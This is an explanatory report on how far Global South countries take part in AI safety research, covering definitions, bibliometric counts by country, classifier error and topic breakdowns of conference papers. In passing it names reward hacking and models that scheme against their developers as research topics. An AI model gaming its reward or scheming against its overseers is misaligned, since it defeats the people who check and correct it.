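# Global South participation in AI safety research and how research agendas differ by region

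## What is being measured: regions, fields and research agendas

AI safety research studies how artificial intelligence can cause harm and how to prevent it. A small group of countries, led by the United States and China, produces much of the published work, while people almost everywhere use AI systems or are affected by decisions those systems help make. Many researchers argue that countries in Africa, Latin America and much of Asia take too small a part in this research, that researchers there would choose different problems, and that AI would be safer if they had the chance to work on them.

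The argument is partly about facts and partly about definitions. People use "Global South", "participation" and "AI safety" in several senses, and changing the definition can reverse a finding even when the data stay the same.

### Which countries make up the Global South

The Global South refers to the low- and middle-income countries of Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and most of Asia. Some writers prefer "Global Majority", because most of the world's people live in these countries. Nobody disputes that Kenya or Bolivia belongs, but people disagree about whether to include China, India and Singapore, where a good deal of AI research is done.

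UNCTAD, the United Nations' trade body, separates developing from developed economies by geography rather than income. UNCTAD's *Classifications* lists the developing economies as Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, all of Asia except Israel, Japan and South Korea, and Oceania except Australia and New Zealand. UN statisticians keep the division on the understanding that each state decides for itself whether it is developing or developed.

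The World Bank sorts 218 economies into four groups by national income per person. The groups in its *Who moves up and why?* (2026) apply until the end of June 2027. Singapore is in the high-income group, and China is just below it. Human Progress' *China Nearly Enters the World Bank's High-Income Group* gives China's income per person as $14,230, against a threshold of $14,375. By this measure, one more year of growth could move China out of the Global South.

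*A new writing series*, a Brookings Institution essay by the computer scientist Chinasa Okolo (2025), gives a third list. It defines the Global Majority as communities in Africa, Oceania, the Middle East, Latin America, the Caribbean, and Central, South and Southeast Asia. This excludes East Asia, and therefore China. Okolo describes India as the first Global Majority country with an AI safety institute, a government body that tests AI models and studies their risks. India launched its institute in January 2025, but *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) lists Singapore among the countries that founded institutes after the first AI safety summit in 2023. Okolo presumably excludes Singapore, although it is in Southeast Asia, because it is rich.

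| List | China | India | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNCTAD, developing economies | in | in | in |
| World Bank, low and middle incomes | in, by $145 | in | out |
| Okolo, Global Majority | region not named | in | region named, country apparently out |

The choice of list greatly affects research counts. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, ranks countries by their highly cited AI safety articles. The top ten in ETO's *AI safety* includes three Global South countries by the UN's list, two by the World Bank's, and only India by Okolo's. Indian institutions contributed to 2% of the highly cited articles and Chinese institutions to 16%, so a total for "the Global South" that includes China mostly reflects China's output. India, which is on every list, causes a milder version of the same problem, because its output is large enough to make a total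 that includes it a poor guide to Kenya or Bolivia.

Rioux, Melonio and Naudet (2025), in *Beyond "dichotomania"*, a paper from the French development agency, found 61 countries that some official lists class as developed and others as developing. They conclude that the Global South is a political identity based on shared dissatisfaction with the international order, with no fixed list of members. In that sense, China has a fair claim to belong, whatever its income. But the label fits China badly if it is meant to describe who lacks laboratories and computing power. The practical answer is to give figures both with and without China. There is precedent for this in UNCTAD (2018), which maintained a separate statistical group for developing economies excluding China.

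### Three meanings of participation

Suppose a Kenyan researcher at a university in London writes a paper on building language models for Swahili. The paper is British if classified by institution, Kenyan if classified by the author's origin, and East African if classified by subject, since most Swahili speakers live in East Africa. All three classifications are correct, so studies of "participation" that use different ones can easily contradict each other.

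Most counts assign papers to countries by their authors' institutions, because papers list affiliations. ETO credits an article to a country if at least one author works for an organisation there. Its notes call this "nationality", but it does not record authors' citizenship. The measure is a reasonable guide to where salaries, computers and students are.

Researchers' origin is much harder to count than their institutional address, because papers don't list it and the two can differ. Chan, Okolo and colleagues (2021), in *The Limits of Global Inclusion in AI Development*, looked at the laboratories that American technology companies had opened in Africa. The director of Google's laboratory in Accra, Ghana, was from Senegal and had worked at Facebook in California. The director of Microsoft's in Nairobi had come from the company's laboratory in India and had earlier worked for Xerox in France.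 Chan and colleagues thought such laboratories had few local people, both among the leaders and in the general workforce. Their examples are five years old, and the staff will have changed. But an institutional tally still counts a paper from the Nairobi laboratory as Kenyan, regardless of where the researchers are from.

A study can also be about a country without involving anyone from it. Chan and colleagues warn that data from the Global South often reflect an outsider's view. They give the example of India, where several people may share one phone. A fairness test that treats each record as one person then gives wrong results. A researcher who grew up with shared phones would probably spot this problem, which someone who had only downloaded the dataset might miss.

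All three measures miss some work, including data labelling, which contributes to AI systems but does not lead to authorship. Chan and colleagues report that people who labelled data for the company Samasource earned around $8 a day.

These distinctions matter to funders. A scholarship that takes a Kenyan student to London increases participation by origin but does nothing for Kenyan institutions. A Nairobi laboratory with an entirely foreign staff increases participation by location but not by origin. A grant for an American university to test chatbots in Swahili changes the subject of the research without increasing participation by either measure.

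### AI safety and AI ethics

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), a study of ten AI conferences, defines AI safety in the narrow sense as "aligning, interpreting, or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control", help with weapons of mass destruction, and catastrophic risk. Misalignment means that a system pursues goals other than the ones people meant it to have, and catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a very large scale, up to human extinction. This scope comes from the safety frameworks of the leading AI companies and from statements from within the field about what it should study.

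In the broad sense, AI safety covers any serious harm from AI to people, societies or the environment. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) say in *What Is AI Safety?* that a project belongs to the field if and only if its purpose is "preventing or reducing harms from AI systems' development and deployment".

Silva defines AI ethics as "research on harms AI systems cause to people and groups", such as discrimination, loss of privacy and unfair burdens. AI ethics is therefore part of AI safety under the broad definition of safety, but under the narrow definition the two are related fields with little contact.

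Narrow AI safety and AI ethics developed separately. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace narrow AI safety to the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about machines far more intelligent than people, and to a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which turned concerns about such machines into five engineering problems. These include reward hacking, where a system finds a way to score well without doing the task. The 2016 paper is an early example of a research agenda, which is a list of questions, sometimes ranked, that a field, funder or government wants researchers to study. AI ethics came out of social science and critical theory, and its researchers mostly examined systems already in use. Roytburg and Miller mapped the co-authors of 6,442 papers at twelve conferences and found that 83.1%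 of collaborations were within one field. The fields overlap more than that figure suggests, because the papers were sorted by keywords and 51% of authors with two or more papers had matched keywords from both lists.

The number of papers counted as safety research depends heavily on the definition. When Silva applied the narrow definition to 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety, only 27.3% stayed in that class. Another 31.0% moved to a separate class for reliability and explanation, and 32.1% moved to general machine learning. The two classifications agreed much more on ethics, with 81.1% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics papers keeping that label.

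A definition of AI safety can be broad in the techniques it covers or in the kinds of harm it covers. ETO describes its own definition as broad, and its *How we define AI safety tools* includes research on the robustness of AI systems, the explanation of their outputs, and bias. But ETO counts only harms that follow directly from what a system does in use, so it excludes an article on how AI might eventually destabilise certain governments. It also excludes research agendas and most research on the responsible production of training data, and policy research is less likely to qualify. ETO's definition therefore covers many techniques but few kinds of harm, while Harding and Kirk-Giannini's covers many of both.

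A country's count of AI safety papers depends on how the field is defined. Suppose a researcher in Accra studies how AI affects clerical jobs, and a team in Chile measures how much water a data centre uses. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would call both projects AI safety, as would Segun and colleagues, a group of mostly African researchers who include socio-economic and environmental harms among the field's concerns. Silva classifies labour and environmental impact as ethics, and ETO would most likely count neither project. A low count for a country can therefore mean that little research is done there, or that researchers there work on topics that the count excluded.

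A researcher who defines AI safety to exclude labour and then reports that AI safety neglects labour has assumed part of the result. Silva acknowledges this problem with race, and so also recorded details that do not depend on the label, such as the words each abstract uses for the harm it describes.

Those who define AI safety narrowly have a decent case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review that began with a mandate from governments at the 2023 summit, now covers only "emerging risks" from frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose models. Its foreword gives two reasons: these risks are highly uncertain, so careful analysis is especially valuable, and the report is meant to complement a separate UN scientific panel. Roytburg and Miller also record, without endorsing it, the practical worry that calls for justice or inclusion often give engineers nothing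 specific to build.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue for a broad definition of AI safety because a field's boundaries affect what researchers read, whom they work with, and who gets to speak as an expert when politicians ask about AI. If labour is not considered a safety topic, politicians are unlikely to consult people who study it. The two authors think every effort to reduce harm should compete on its merits. Segun and colleagues add that if powerful states attend mainly to the technical side of safety, global rules may overlook AI's socio-economic effects, to which they consider Africa more vulnerable.

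A narrow definition of AI safety is harmless if other people study the harms it leaves out with comparable money and influence. If they don't, the definition in effect gives some people's problems priority over others'. Choosing a definition can't settle which is the case.

### Three claims and the evidence each needs

Writers on this subject tend to move quickly from who does the research to how safe AI is. Okolo gets from the underrepresentation of non-Western communities to less robust AI systems within a paragraph. Segun and colleagues go from the small African contribution to governance measures that miss the continent's problems. Chan and colleagues warned in 2021 that, unless more people got the opportunity to lead AI development, the future might hold only systems unsuited to the places that use them. Each may be right, but each argument joins up separate claims:

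1. A few countries produce most AI safety research.
2. This concentration changes which questions researchers ask.
3. The questions that nobody asks leave AI less safe.

Researchers can test whether a few countries dominate AI safety research by counting, provided they define which countries they mean, what belongs to the field and what counts as participation. They also need a baseline for comparison. A country with 2% of the world's safety papers may look badly underrepresented relative to its population but typical relative to its share of all AI research.

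Whether geographic concentration changes the questions researchers study is harder to establish. If researchers in Nairobi and London study different things, the cause could be geography, but the Londoners may also be computer scientists and the Kenyans lawyers, or the two groups may have different funders. A fair comparison would match people by discipline, seniority and funding. Stronger evidence would come from cases where an agenda changed after a committee took on new members or a grant came from a new source. Surveys of priorities are less useful because researchers do not always study what they said they would like to once they have the money. If researchers everywhere compete for the same conferences and grants, moving the laboratories would change research agendas very little.

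Showing that the gaps make AI less safe requires examples of systems that passed their tests and then failed in a particular language or place, with some reason to think the missing research would have caught the problem. Chan and colleagues cite work from 2017 in which image classifiers recognised bridegrooms less accurately in pictures from Ethiopia and Pakistan than in pictures from the United States. The large public image collections used to train such classifiers were heavily American and European, which plausibly caused the failure. The example doesn't show that the researchers' location mattered, since a team anywhere can run the test once somebody has thought of it. Showing that would require evidence that people from the affected places find such failures sooner, or find kinds that others overlook.

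A reader can accept some of these claims without accepting the others. The fairness argument, which Chan and colleagues also make, depends only on the concentration and the moral view that power and profit from AI should be more widely spread, so it would hold even if spreading them made AI no safer. Someone who worries mainly about human extinction might agree that concentration skews which questions get studied and still think the neglected questions concern smaller harms. That view is harder to defend if a safeguard that works in English fails in Swahili, because anyone intent on misuse can switch to Swahili.

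## Counts of papers by country

Researchers count papers by country to see how far a few countries dominate AI safety research. This is a form of bibliometrics, the measurement of a research field through its papers, authors and citations. They start with a corpus, a large database of papers, then use one rule to pick out the papers on AI safety and another to assign each paper to a country. Researchers choose different rules, which can shift a country's share by ten percentage points or more.

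### How a count works

The simplest way to pick out papers is a search string, a set of words that must appear in the title or abstract. Choosing the words takes judgement. *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Lenders and Oloo, 2024), a review of 1,570 papers, at first used terms like "bias in Machine Learning" but dropped them because "bias" is also a mathematical term and the search returned far too many papers. *Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) built its search around "bias" and removed the irrelevant papers by hand.

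Counts based on search strings can miss papers whose authors use a different name for the same work. *Global trends and governance insights in AI safety* (Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan, 2025) counted papers in the Scopus database and found the United States and the United Kingdom contributed most. ETO, the Georgetown University data project, does not rely on a search string and ranks China second and the United Kingdom fourth. A likely reason is that many Chinese engineers work on the robustness of AI systems without calling it AI safety.

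The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) identifies safety articles with a classifier, a statistical model that labels each article based on its title and abstract. According to ETO's *Documentation*, staff first marked 2,806 articles by hand as safety or not safety. Other researchers independently judged 256 of these, and the two judgements agreed 75% of the time. The staff then wrote 83 rules, most of them based on keywords, place of publication or year, and trained the model on the labels that the rules produced. In a check against hand-marked articles, 73.1% of those the model had tagged as safety were about safety, and the model had found 79.8% of all the safety articles.

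ETO's current tables imply about 56,000 safety articles. At those error rates, about 15,000 of them are not about safety, and the model has missed about 10,000 others that are. These errors distort a comparison between countries only if they affect some countries more than others. They may well do so, because the model depends on wording and the hand-marked articles came partly from AI conferences and workshops. The model could be more likely to miss papers written for a different audience.

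Then each paper needs a country. Hung (2025), in *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, gives the example of a paper with six authors, four of them at American institutions, one at a Chinese institution and one at a French institution. If the French author's name comes first, the three usual methods give these results:

| Method | United States | China | France |
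|---|---|---|---|
| Whole counting: one credit per country | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fractional counting: one credit, split by author | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| First-author counting | 0 | 0 | 1 |

ETO uses whole counting, so country shares can add up to more than 100%, while Hung uses fractional counting. First-author counting is a rough guide to leadership, since the first author of a computer science paper has usually done most of the work.

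Many papers have no known country, because the database lacks their authors' affiliations. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) could not assign a country to 39.3% of the AI papers published in 2024. It puts China's share that year at 17.8%, while Hung puts it at 33.1%, although both used OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research. Hung's country shares add up to 100%, with no category for unplaced papers. Removing the unplaced papers from Stanford HAI's total raises China's share to 29.2%, so missing affiliations explain most of the difference. ETO also keeps unplaced papers in its total. This lowers every country's share, so the ratio between two countries is more reliable than either country's percentage.

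### AI safety papers from 2019 to 2024

The table gives the Emerging Technology Observatory's figures for the seven countries with the most safety articles. Top-cited articles are the 10% of each year's articles with the most citations. The last column gives the share of each country's safety articles that are top-cited.

| Country | Articles | Share of world | Growth, 2019–2024 | Top-cited articles | Top-cited as share of own |
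|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 66% | 1,643 | 13.9% |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 365% | 916 | 13.5% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 139% | 264 | 10.2% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 119% | 313 | 12.7% |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 1,481% | 100 | 4.3% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 3% | 137% | 209 | 14.1% |
| Australia | 1,186 | 2% | 177% | 230 | 19.4% |

No African or Latin American country is in the top ten. Japan is tenth with 931 articles over six years, so every country in those two regions published fewer.

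India published nearly 16 times as many safety articles in 2024 as in 2019, an increase of 1,481%. If its output grew at a steady rate, it rose from about 65 articles to about 1,000. The same assumption gives about 2,500 articles in 2024 for the United States, 2,100 for China and around 600 each for Germany and the United Kingdom. India ranks fifth over the whole period but was probably third by the end of it. Some of the growth may come from the classifier, since a model that uses the year of publication can tag recent articles more readily.

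Indian AI safety articles are cited much less than American or Chinese ones. About 14% of American and Chinese articles are top-cited, compared with about 4% of Indian ones. This ranking compares articles from the same year, so the recent growth of Indian research does not explain the gap. That growth does distort ETO's average of 13 citations per Indian article, compared with 48 per American article, because most of the Indian articles have had less time to collect citations.

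Part of the gap exists across AI research as a whole. In the Emerging Technology Observatory's table for the field, 6% of Indian articles are top-cited, against 16% of American ones. Whole counting also favors countries with many foreign collaborators, because a top-cited American paper with one Chinese co-author counts as top-cited for both countries. These figures don't measure the quality of Indian papers, but they do show that the papers have less influence on what other researchers read than their number suggests.

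A small country can have that influence. Singapore has 165 top-cited safety articles, more than India. It published too few safety articles overall to make the top ten countries, so at least 18% of them are top-cited. Researchers at Nanyang Technological University contributed to 75 of the top-cited articles.

### Why the American share fell from 40% to 21%

ETO's first count, *The state of global AI safety research*, covered 2017 to 2022 and found American authors on 40% of about 30,000 articles. Its second, *Still a drop in the bucket*, covered 2018 to 2023 and found them on 30% of about 45,000. The figure for 2019 to 2024 is 21%. Each period shares five of its six years with the one before, so a real change in the American share should appear gradually. Drops of about ten points each time suggest that something else affected the figures.

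When the American share first fell, China's share stayed at 12% and Europe's went from 19% to 18%. The combined share of articles from other countries and from no known country rose from about 29% to about 40%, an increase of about 9,300 articles. The rest of the world could not have written all of these, since its largest producers, India, Canada, Australia and Japan, published only about 5,900 articles between them from 2019 to 2024. Many of the extra articles probably had no known country. If the combined share had stayed at 29%, the American share would have been about 35% or 36%, so missing data seems to account for roughly half of the first fall.

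The second fall came after ETO rebuilt its data in October 2025. In its notice of the change, *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates*, ETO warned that corrections to authors' affiliations had lowered some countries' counts. ETO also dropped Web of Science as a source, which removed about 7% of publications, spread fairly evenly across regions. In a later notice, *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, ETO said that the figures for 2019 to 2024 use the rebuilt data.

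The American count fell, though growth in American output should have raised it. The second count implies about 13,500 American articles, or about 12,600 without Web of Science. Replacing 2018 with 2024 should then have raised the count to nearly 14,000, which is 25% of the current total. ETO's table has 11,829, or 21%. By this estimate, four of the nine points come from the new method.

Together, the two estimates suggest that method and missing data account for about half of the 19-point fall. Figures for AI research in general suggest a similar split. *The state of global AI research* gave the United States 18% of all AI articles for 2017 to 2022, and ETO's current figure is 14%. The same proportional fall would have reduced the American share of safety research from 40% to 31%. These are rough estimates, and only a count of the same years with both the old and the new data could determine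 the split.

The rest of the fall in the American share is probably real, because China and India have increased their output much faster than the United States. China's share stayed at 12%, but it would most likely have risen if the number of articles not assigned to a country hadn't grown. The ratio of American to Chinese safety articles has fallen from 3.3 in the first count to 1.7 now.

### Research on bias in AI

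*Whose fairness?* is a study of who writes about bias, one of the main subjects of AI ethics. Four of its five authors work at the Center for AI Research Nepal. The team searched five databases for papers from 2015 onwards, added the proceedings of FAccT, the main conference on fairness in AI, and followed citations in the papers they found to find others. After reading through the results, they kept 692 papers.

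| Country | Papers with any author there | Papers with first author there |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 389 | 337 |
| United Kingdom | 79 | 47 |
| China | 60 | 51 |
| Germany | 60 | 39 |
| Italy | 27 | 18 |
| India | 25 | 20 |

American institutions account for 48.7% of first authors. India has the most papers of any country in the regions that Shrestha and colleagues consider underrepresented, and it has only 20 with an Indian first author. (The paper also gives the British total as 70 in one place, which would still leave the United Kingdom second.)

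Indian researchers are first authors on 20 of the 25 papers they took part in, or 80%, compared with 59% for British researchers. Only five of India's papers have first authors from other countries, so secondary authorship does not explain its low total. The most frequent partnerships are between the United States and the United Kingdom (29 papers), Canada (17), Germany (14) and China (13).

Shrestha and colleagues also sorted the papers into five topics and tested whether countries differ in what they study. They do, to a modest extent. China has 17.2% of the first authors on language models and text processing but only 1.3% on general methods for defining and reducing bias, where the United States has 58.3%. The measure of the overall difference is Cramér's V, which runs from 0, when every country has the same mix of topics, to 1, when the country tells you the topic. It comes from a chi-square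 statistic, which adds up the gaps between the actual number of papers in each category and the number expected if country made no difference:

V = √(χ² / (n × (k − 1)))

Here n is the number of papers and k is the number of topics, which is smaller than the number of countries. Shrestha and colleagues report a χ² of 123.78 and a V of 0.23, which they call a weak to moderate association. Solving for n gives about 580 papers.

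This is some evidence that research questions vary with place, but we can infer little from it about most of the Global South. The test covered only the eleven countries with at least ten first-authored papers, which produced about 580 of the 692 papers (84%), and left out the other 41 countries. It also did not separate the effect of geography from that of discipline or funding. For example, China's larger share of the papers on language models could simply reflect how many Chinese computer scientists work on them.

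Shrestha and colleagues found no link between how many papers a country publishes and its median citations per paper, with a correlation of 0.07 across eleven countries. The median American paper has 13 citations, compared with 21 for Canada and 19 for Austria, while China and India have the lowest medians. With so few countries, a correlation would have to reach about 0.6 to be statistically significant, so the test could easily have missed a moderate link. Medians also don't reflect the influence of the few most cited papers. The top three have 14,541 citations between them, more than a fifth of the total for all 692 papers.

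### Counting the countries with no papers

Shrestha and colleagues measure inequality between countries with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every country has the same number of papers and 1 when one country has them all. They get 0.784 for first-authored papers, but they include only the 52 countries with at least one such paper, so the figure doesn't reflect the countries that have none.

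There are about 195 countries in the world, which leaves about 143 with no first-authored papers in the corpus. Putting them back is easy. When countries with no papers join the list, the distance from perfect concentration shrinks in proportion to the share of countries that have papers:

New Gini = 1 − (52 / 195) × (1 − 0.784) = 0.94

The original version, which includes only contributing countries, can also rise when participation broadens. If a researcher in a country with no papers publishes one, the field becomes slightly more equal, but the new country joins the bottom of the list and the Gini rises from 0.784 to 0.786. Over all 195 countries, it falls slightly, as it should. Measuring progress with the Gini should therefore include countries with no papers.

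Comparing a country's AI safety papers with its AI research overall is more useful than either figure, because neither accounts for how much a country could reasonably be expected to publish. A Gini of 0 would require Tuvalu to publish as many papers as India, so even a very fair world would have a high Gini.

### Whether safety research is more concentrated than AI research

Stanford HAI gives each region's share of all English-language AI papers in computer science for 2024. The right-hand column leaves out papers with no known country.

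| Region | Share of all AI papers | Share of papers with a known country |
|---|---|---|
| East Asia and Pacific | 26.42% | 42.2% |
| Europe and Central Asia | 13.52% | 21.6% |
| South Asia | 8.25% | 13.2% |
| North America | 8.18% | 13.1% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 4.27% | 6.8% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 1.21% | 1.9% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.83% | 1.3% |
| Unknown | 37.33% | – |

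Sub-Saharan Africa has more than one in seven of the world's people but 1.3% of AI papers overall, about a tenth of its share of the population. At that rate, a corpus of 692 papers would include about nine from the region. A near-absence of African papers from *Whose fairness?* is therefore roughly in line with Africa's share of AI research, and a corpus of that size is too small to show whether its share of bias research is even lower. ETO's published tables cover only ten countries, so they don't show whether its share of safety research is lower either.

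For China and India there are enough papers to compare. The table uses whole counting throughout:

| Country | All AI (ETO, 2019–2024) | AI safety (ETO, 2019–2024) | AI bias (Shrestha and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14% | 21% | 56% |
| China | 25% | 12% | 9% |
| India | 10% | 4% | 4% |

The United States produces 1.4 times as many AI articles as India, 5 times as many on AI safety and nearly 16 times as many on bias. Safety makes up 4.5% of American AI articles, 1.5% of Chinese ones and 1.2% of Indian ones. Germany, at 3.9%, and the United Kingdom, at 3.2%, are closer to the United States. Wealth does not fully explain these differences, since Japan is a rich country and its share is only 1.6%.

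The two largest producers have 33% of safety articles and 39% of all AI articles, so safety research is no more dependent on a couple of countries than AI research as a whole. However, the leading countries differ, and safety articles are more concentrated in the rich English-speaking countries and Germany. Among the ten largest producers in each field, China and India have half of the AI articles but only 29% of the safety articles.

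The American lead is largest in research on bias, which is a little surprising because people often expect AI ethics to be more international than AI safety. The way Shrestha and colleagues collected their papers may partly explain this. They followed citations, which lead from well-known papers to other well-known papers, and the one conference they searched separately began in the United States.

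Over a longer period, the evidence that the Global South is catching up in AI research comes almost entirely from China and India. Their combined share of the world's AI papers rose from 6% in 2000 to 46% in 2025, according to Hung. In Hung's data, the share from all countries other than China, India, the European Union, the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and Singapore fell every year, from 22% in 2021 to 18% in 2025. These other countries include all of Africa and Latin America and most countries in Asia, along with a few rich countries such as Australia and Switzerland.

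### Work that the databases miss

All these counts come from databases of mostly English-language research, so a Brazilian law professor who writes in Portuguese about automated welfare decisions may not appear in any of them. The Emerging Technology Observatory counts only articles with an English title or abstract, partly because Chinese policies have made Chinese-language records hard to obtain. Lenders and Oloo also excluded non-English papers. Shrestha and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully distinguish a lack of research from a lack of coverage, but they think better coverage would be unlikely to reverse the overall pattern.

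India has 10% of the AI articles in ETO's tables but 4% of the safety articles. Language does not explain the difference, because Indian researchers publish mostly in English and the rule is the same for both tables. Gaps in the databases would explain it only if they omitted Indian safety research much more often than other Indian AI research. That could be true of policy reports, but ETO's definition already excludes most policy research.

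The objection has more force for China, because ETO covers little of the large literature in Chinese. Still, China would need about 9,700 more safety articles, more than the 6,772 ETO found, to bring its share up to the 25% it has in AI as a whole. Even that many would be enough only if ETO had missed no Chinese articles on other AI topics, which is unlikely. ETO probably undercounts China's total output, but the missing articles probably don't explain why safety is such a small part of it.

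Language could affect the count most in Latin America, which publishes in Spanish and Portuguese. For the region's share of AI papers to match its roughly 8% of the world's population, the databases would have to miss between three and four papers for each one they include. That is a large undercount, but some of it is easy to believe. Sub-Saharan Africa would need about twelve missing papers for each one included, and many of its universities work in English, so missing papers could narrow its gap but are very unlikely to close it.

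Missing affiliations could change the African figure more than language does. Stanford HAI lists an author's limited publication record among the reasons a paper has no known country. OpenAlex sometimes infers an affiliation from an author's recent papers, which can't work for someone publishing for the first time. Papers by new researchers at small universities are therefore probably more likely to have no known country. If one in twenty of the papers with no known country came from sub-Saharan Africa, the region's share would rise from 0.83% to 2.7%. The problem may be growing. Najko, in *Decrease in affiliation metadata*, compared an older version of OpenAlex with its replacement and found that only about 6% of the Elsevier articles from 2025 had affiliations in the new version. Counts for 2025 and later will need checking before they are used to identify trends.

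Paper counts can also make research look less concentrated than it is, because ETO's corpus leaves out work that companies and armed forces don't publish. The leading AI companies are mostly American, with Chinese companies some way behind, so including their unpublished safety research would mainly raise the counts of countries that already lead.

If writing in English is a barrier, AI writing tools should lower it. *Conversion Without Redistribution* (2026) tests this on 51,840 journal articles from 2019 to 2024. It compares two fields where good prose matters a lot, communication and marketing, with two where it matters less, geometry and condensed matter physics. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the share of first authors from low- and lower-middle-income countries grew more in the first pair than in the second. Relative to 2022, the difference was 3.7 percentage points in 2023 and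 2.9 in 2024. No other measure, including whether a paper had any author from these countries and how many highly cited papers they produced, showed a clear gain in both years.

A second test in the same study covered 154 countries and ten fields and found no general shift in output towards poorer countries. The study has no data on who used the tools, and none of its fields is AI research. Its results fit the idea that help with English lets some researchers lead papers they would have worked on anyway, but doesn't change how data, money and contacts are distributed.

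## What safety and ethics papers study

Several groups have used language models to sort AI safety papers by topic, and they broadly agree that the papers mostly study AI models and very rarely the people who use them. Their results describe the research agenda that a newcomer from Nairobi or São Paulo would meet, but not where that agenda came from. None of the groups compared authors in different countries.

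### How a language model sorted 69,290 papers

Silva collected the titles and abstracts of main-track papers from ten conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Four cover machine learning, three language processing and three ethics. The ethics conferences are small and supplied only 2.5% of the papers.

A DeepSeek language model first sorted each paper into one of four classes: safety in the narrow sense, ethics, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. It was instructed to choose safety or ethics when in doubt, and it put 8,374 papers in those two classes. Another version of the model then rated how central safety or ethics was to each of these papers. Excluding papers that treated it as a side note left 2,182 on safety and 4,226 on ethics.

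To check the labels, Silva gave samples of the papers to a second model, Gemma. The two models agreed on 98% of papers at the first step and 85% at the second. Some of that agreement is luck, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.89 for the first step but only 0.46 for the second. A kappa of 0.46 implies that the models would have agreed on about 72% of papers by chance, because most papers pass the second step, so the 85% agreement is less reassuring than it sounds.

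One author then judged 131 labels on which the models disagreed and sided with the original label in 96 cases (73%). The error rate for the whole collection is unknown because nobody checked the papers on which the models agreed, and both could have been wrong. Labeling errors could easily account for differences of a few percentage points, but the main findings involve much larger differences.

### Safety papers mostly study models

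The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Most of the growth came after 2023, when the share was still 1.5%. Ethics papers stayed at roughly 5% to 7%, and by 2025 safety had narrowly overtaken ethics.

A separate count of 55,794 papers at three of the same conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, found that safety made up 6.1% of accepted papers in 2025 and 8.3% in 2026, with NeurIPS 2026 still to come. It also used a DeepSeek model and nearly the same four classes, so the close match is better evidence that the method is stable than that the definitions are right. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) used a different method, grouping more than 100,000 papers from 22 conferences by their text, and also found growth in safety research.

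Three topics make up 72% of Silva's safety papers. The largest is interpretability (35%), the study of how a model produces its outputs. The other two are red-teaming (19%), which means attacking a model to find out how it can go wrong, and alignment training (18%), which means training a model to behave as people intend.

Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, are mainly about the topics most closely tied to catastrophe: biological weapons, tests for dangerous capabilities, models that scheme against their developers, and ways to control a model that might resist. The three-conference count has 101 papers on these topics, or 4.3% of its safety papers. These small shares don't fit well with the common criticism that safety research is preoccupied with human extinction. However, a researcher can study interpretability because she worries about extinction, and both counts leave out the preprints and company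 reports where much of the work on catastrophic risk appears.

The larger difference between safety and ethics papers is in their methods. A paper can appear in several rows of this table:

| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of model internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on models | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Human studies | 1.1% | 10.5% |
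| Data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Evidence from deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits of AI systems | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Automated metrics are scores that a computer calculates, such as the share of harmful requests a model refuses. Most ethics papers rely on them too, and only about a tenth study people. Some of the gap between the fields may come from the conferences, because 97% of the safety papers appeared at machine learning and language conferences, compared with 66% of the ethics papers. The figure of about 1% is approximate, because Silva's checks with the second model covered topics and mentions of harm but not these labels for methods, and an abstract may not mention a small study with human participants. However, the true share would have to be many times higher for studies of people to be common in safety research.

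Only 11% of safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. Part of this gap follows from how Silva defines the terms. Silva defines ethics as research on harm to people, which all but guarantees a high figure, and did not count abstracts that mention only catastrophic risk as mentioning harm to people. An abstract about stopping a model from helping to make a nerve agent could therefore be counted as mentioning no such harm. The definitions don't explain why the safety figure stayed near 11% while the field grew more than thirtyfold.

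Silva's list of ethics topics includes "Global South & decolonial perspectives", which was the main topic of 42 papers in six years, or 1% of ethics research. Environmental and societal impact had fewer, with 33. The list of safety topics has no equivalent category, so a paper on attacking models in Swahili would count as red-teaming. The totals therefore can't show how many safety papers concern the Global South.

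### Silva's explanation

Silva interprets the results using the work of Sylvia Wynter, a theorist who argued that modern Western thought treats white, middle-class men as if they represented all of humanity. Silva argues that AI safety has inherited this idea and counts harm as a catastrophe only if it would reach people like them. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mention race and none names Black or African-diaspora communities.

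Silva predicted from the theory that research on racial harm would not appear where safety researchers publish, that safety papers would rely on evidence from models, and that authors would describe racial harm as bias rather than as a safety problem. Silva also said in advance what would contradict these predictions. All three held, but a simple division of labour would produce the same results. If computer scientists work on models and leave questions about race to colleagues at ethics conferences, safety papers will rarely mention race, whatever their authors believe about humanity. Silva's counts are fairly solid on race, but they don't establish that the theory is correct.

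### How far apart the two fields are

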